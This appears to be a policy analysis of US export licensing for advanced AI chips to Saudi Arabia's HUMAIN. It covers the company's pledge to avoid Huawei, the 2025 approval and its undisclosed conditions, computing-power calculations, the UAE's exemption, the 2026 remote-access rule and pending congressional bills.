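A better argument for selling is that Saudi companies that build their data centers and software around American chips are less likely to switch once Huawei has chips to export. But if HUMAIN had no comparable supplier in the meantime, Washington could demand strict terms. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that American leverage was probably greater than it would be for years to come. They wanted Washington to use it to limit Gulf investment in China's AI and semiconductor industries, among other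 things.

### HUMAIN's promise not to buy from Huawei

Amin gave the best-known assurance in late October 2025 at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported that HUMAIN had given unnamed US officials "detailed guarantees", including one not to buy Huawei equipment. Amin said, "In our case, I will never do that." He was once a vice president at Huawei's telecom equipment business, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin*, though this does not show that he still has ties to the company.

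The promise is clear but narrow. "In our case" refers to HUMAIN, so the promise does not commit the Saudi Data and AI Authority or Aramco Digital, which had their own plans to use Nvidia technology. Nor does it restrict investments in China by HUMAIN's owner, the Public Investment Fund. It covers only purchases from Huawei, not purchases from other Chinese suppliers or Huawei equipment already in a building that HUMAIN might lease. It helps with the risk from Chinese equipment but does not address remote access, because HUMAIN could still rent computing power to a Chinese customer. HUMAIN could also run a model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek without breaking the promise.

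For AI chips, the promise added little to existing US policy. Patel and colleagues report that BIS issued guidance in the week of the May deals that treated the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as an export violation. Even without the promise, HUMAIN would have risked its supply of American chips by filling a data center with Ascend chips. The promise matters more for networking and other equipment that the guidance did not cover.

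Two publications described broader commitments, though neither quoted an agreement. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, wrote that access to Nvidia's chips depended on Saudi Arabia as a whole avoiding Chinese AI technology, and questioned how Washington would enforce this. The Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, in *Buying a brain*, reported that US negotiators had prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centers that would house the chips. That ban would cover more suppliers than Amin's promise, but only at those sites.

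Outsiders cannot check any of these versions, because the US government has not published HUMAIN's guarantees. If HUMAIN's promise is part of a license application or a license condition, BIS can revoke the license if HUMAIN breaks the promise. Officials would still need access to the sites and purchasing records to detect a breach. Al Majalla reported that the two governments had discussed American oversight of the chips, but that Saudi Arabia rejected any arrangement that compromised its "technological sovereignty".

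Amin's statement did not require the rest of the kingdom to stop buying from Huawei, so HUMAIN could keep its promise in full while Saudi telecom companies and government bodies continued to do so. The senators' letter mentioned Saudi partnerships with Huawei without giving details. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested asking Gulf governments to restrict Huawei in their 5G mobile networks, which would make little sense if the company had already left. Both sources date from May 2025 and don't cover Huawei's sales since then.

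## The November 2025 approval and the rules since

On November 19, 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department announced that HUMAIN could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. HUMAIN reported its first Nvidia delivery less than six weeks later and had AMD systems running by August 2026. In July 2026 BIS let selected organizations in the United Arab Emirates import advanced AI chips without a license, but Saudi buyers still need one. Since November 2026 BIS has controlled how much computing power foreign data centers may provide to Chinese companies.

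### The approval and its conditions

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covered HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42. It said "both companies" could purchase up to 35,000 chips, which could mean a combined total. The House Republican Policy Committee put the total at 70,000, or 35,000 each.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | How the department converts other chips into GB300s |
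| Security | "Rigorous" requirements | Standards for buildings, networks and staff |
| Reporting | HUMAIN must report, and BIS monitors compliance | What HUMAIN reports, how often, and whether inspectors visit |
| Customers | Nothing | Whether HUMAIN may rent chips to Chinese companies |
| Timing | Nothing | Delivery schedule and expiry date |

The department also said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some terms were still open when it announced the approval. HUMAIN's promise not to buy from Huawei may be among them, but neither side has confirmed this.

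The best available clue to the terms is the compliance programs of some Emirati companies. According to Morgan Lewis, the companies designed these programs to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and the programs will probably shape what the US government expects of others in the region.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, so that chipmakers and data center operators could invest with more certainty. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements are "rigorous". BIS could publish general standards without revealing any one site's details, as it did for national operators in the AI Diffusion Rule.

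### The US-Saudi AI partnership

The two governments signed two AI agreements that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting US technology. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership.

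The State Department said the partnership includes "the supply of advanced semiconductors", AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment, according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reported that the partnership would use Saudi land, energy and geography to build AI centers for local, regional and global customers.

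These are statements of intent. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, said the lofty official wording could make the visit look like a set of "agreements to make agreements". It counted the chip approval among the visit's concrete results. The partnership gives Saudi Arabia a political argument for more chips, but exporters still need licenses.

### How much 35,000 chips is

HUMAIN announced far larger plans in the same week. It intended to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or "AI infrastructure units" over three years, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The approval covers about 6 percent of that number:

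35,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 5.8%

The real gap is smaller because the 600,000 include chips for data centers in the United States, and those chips need no export license. HUMAIN did not say how it would divide the total.

Two projects with American companies were also much larger than the approval allowed. Amazon Web Services was to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and HUMAIN was to build a data center of at least 500 megawatts for xAI. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, the approval let existing Nvidia plans go ahead "without delay". That is plausible for the 18,000 chips announced in May 2025, but most of the later plans would need further licenses.

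The approval was nevertheless large by the standards of the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia lists the GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second for each processor on 4-bit numbers, without sparsity. MacTOPS is half of that, 7,500, so the TPP is:

2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

On 8-bit numbers the result is only 40,000, so the 4-bit figure counts. For the whole approval:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

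2.1 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 2.7

HUMAIN alone could therefore buy 2.7 times as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all Saudi buyers under ordinary licenses from 2025 to 2027. The approval also exceeds the 1.58 billion TPP that the kingdom could have reached at most by giving government assurances, but it is about half of the 4.27 billion TPP that one approved national operator could have held by the end of 2026.

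By this measure, a GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ratio of 2.5 was for the older GB200, which is slower at 4-bit calculations. At 60,000 TPP each, HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips total 1.08 billion TPP, so they would have exceeded the ordinary limit after all.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the department counted single processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, and the totals would double if the department counted modules.

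### Deliveries in 2026, and the October plan

Tareq Amin announced HUMAIN's first shipment of Nvidia chips on December 29, 2025, without saying how many had arrived.

On August 31, 2026, AMD (2026) announced that systems with its MI355X chip were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". HUMAIN rents them out for training and running AI models. Amin expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips during the year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*. AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts starting in 2027.

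In October HUMAIN announced the program with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), citing The National, gave the details:

- **14 megawatts** of B300s, about 6,000 chips, starting in late 2026;
- **50 megawatts** of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, for an unnamed American customer by June 2027;
- **20 megawatts** of Vera Rubin for HUMAIN's own cloud service by July or August 2027.

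The two Vera Rubin projects will use roughly 21,000 chips and still depended on final agreements.

Neither HUMAIN nor BIS has said publicly whether the 2025 approval covers this program. The number of chips is below 35,000, but the approval is measured in GB300 equivalents and Vera Rubin chips are much faster. If the department converts them by TPP, manufacturers' specifications give these rough results:

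| Chips | Number | TPP per chip | GB300 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, expected in 2026 | 13,000 | about 60,400 | 13,100 |
| Nvidia B300 | 6,000 | up to 60,000 | up to 6,000 |
| Vera Rubin for HUMAIN's cloud | 6,000 | 140,000 | 14,000 |
| Vera Rubin for the American customer | 15,000 | 140,000 | 35,000 |

The Vera Rubin figure uses Nvidia's training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and the chips are divided in proportion to the megawatts. The American customer's share alone would use up the whole approval. HUMAIN's other chips would come to about 33,000 GB300 equivalents, which leaves little room for the Nvidia chips delivered since December 2025.

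The October program as a whole therefore probably needs new licenses. The B300s could fall under the existing approval, and the American customer might obtain its own license. The Vera Rubin chips for HUMAIN's cloud are harder to fit under that approval, because a license covers only the goods described in the application and Nvidia had not begun delivering that generation in November 2025.

HUMAIN is also looking for foreign tenants. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reported a preliminary agreement for the cloud company Nebius to take up to 50 megawatts at a site on the Red Sea. Renting space to a foreign company does not remove the license requirement, because the chips would still go to Saudi Arabia.

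### Why the UAE received better terms

Until July 2026, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had the same status under the chip rules because both were in country group D:4 and neither was in A:5 or A:6. On July 10, BIS removed the UAE from D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, which includes most close US allies.

The better country group did not free all Emirati buyers from licensing. As Morgan Lewis explains, BIS kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips unless the recipient and all end users are on a new list of approved organizations. The list includes:

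- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry, but not state-owned companies;
- subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies;
- two Emirati AI companies, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define.

Listed organizations remain subject to the rules on prohibited users and uses.

BIS gave three reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States, its support for US security interests, and its commitments to protect American technology from diversion. It also cited the US-UAE agreement of May 2025, which includes a planned 5-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi.

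No similar rule for Saudi Arabia is publicly known, and BIS has not explained the difference. Defense ties alone do not fully explain it, because Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with Washington in November 2025, although the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status that only India shared at the time. Emirati companies had also built compliance programs around earlier US approvals. Al Majalla reported that Saudi Arabia rejected arrangements limiting its "technological sovereignty", which, if correct, suggests that the kingdom may be less willing to accept close supervision.

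Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers other Gulf countries comparable treatment. HUMAIN would benefit only if BIS listed it by name, because an exemption for government agencies would not cover a state-owned company. If BIS also set the condition it gave the two Emirati companies, HUMAIN would have to become American in some sense, which would be difficult for a company the Saudi state created to build national AI capacity.

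### The license requirement since November 2026

The rule that formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026, exactly a year after HUMAIN's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

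The rule restored the earlier license requirement for D:4 countries, including Saudi Arabia. It also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption does not cover D:4 countries, so in this respect BIS now treats Saudi Arabia more strictly than the countries it singled out for diversion risk. Amazon, for example, could import chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a license but would need one in Riyadh.

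### The control on remote access

Before this rule, a foreign data center could generally rent advanced AI chips to Chinese customers unless its license conditions prohibited this. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

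BIS now requires a license to supply chips to any data center if the exporter knows that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. In GB300s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

That is fewer than three of Nvidia's largest server racks and less than 0.6 percent of the amount approved for HUMAIN. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers that share work, so an operator could not avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several connected sites.

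Exporters to Saudi Arabia already had to apply for a license, so the rule matters most after the chips arrive. If the owner or operator of a Saudi data center later decides to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it must first obtain a license, even if the operator took no part in the original purchase. HUMAIN's unpublished conditions may already restrict Chinese customers, but the rule adds a public limit that also covers other Saudi operators.

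*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) says that officials will decide applications case by case. The control covers indirect access, so it should apply to a Chinese company that rents chips through an intermediary, and BIS expects data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The control does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these less dangerous, but an operator would have to ensure that the customer used the chips for nothing else.

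The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, without limiting how long it keeps it. In computing power, 200 GB300s equal about 758 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100:

2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could thus train a model of that kind without exceeding the limit, but not one that needs as much computing power as the leading models of 2026. The control makes large training projects much harder to run abroad without a license.

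Data center operators that already provided more than the threshold to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS says that those without one by then may "face future export restrictions". AMD did not name HUMAIN's customers outside the kingdom, so it is unclear whether HUMAIN needs to apply.

Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier remote access was legal are contestable. BIS's published position since 2009 gives operators a reasonable defense for services they provided before the rule.

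BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and a less favorable status under US export controls. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three further changes to US technology controls. They differ greatly in what they would mean for Saudi Arabia.

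The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the largest direct effect. Before export, advanced AI chips would need a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Saudi buyers would still need licenses, but location checks would become a legal requirement instead of a condition that BIS could choose to include.

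Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia would require location verification from specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States, a group that would presumably include HUMAIN. Nvidia gave no start date. The research center CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could show that a chip has left Saudi Arabia for China, but not that it has moved across Riyadh or who is using it remotely.

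The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill doesn't list Saudi Arabia as an adversary, so Congress would gain no new power over HUMAIN's licenses. The bill would also exempt trusted American companies from some licensing outside the listed countries. That could make it easier for Amazon or xAI to install their own chips in the kingdom and would give American operators an advantage over HUMAIN.

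**The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It would not change the licensing of finished chips for Saudi Arabia.
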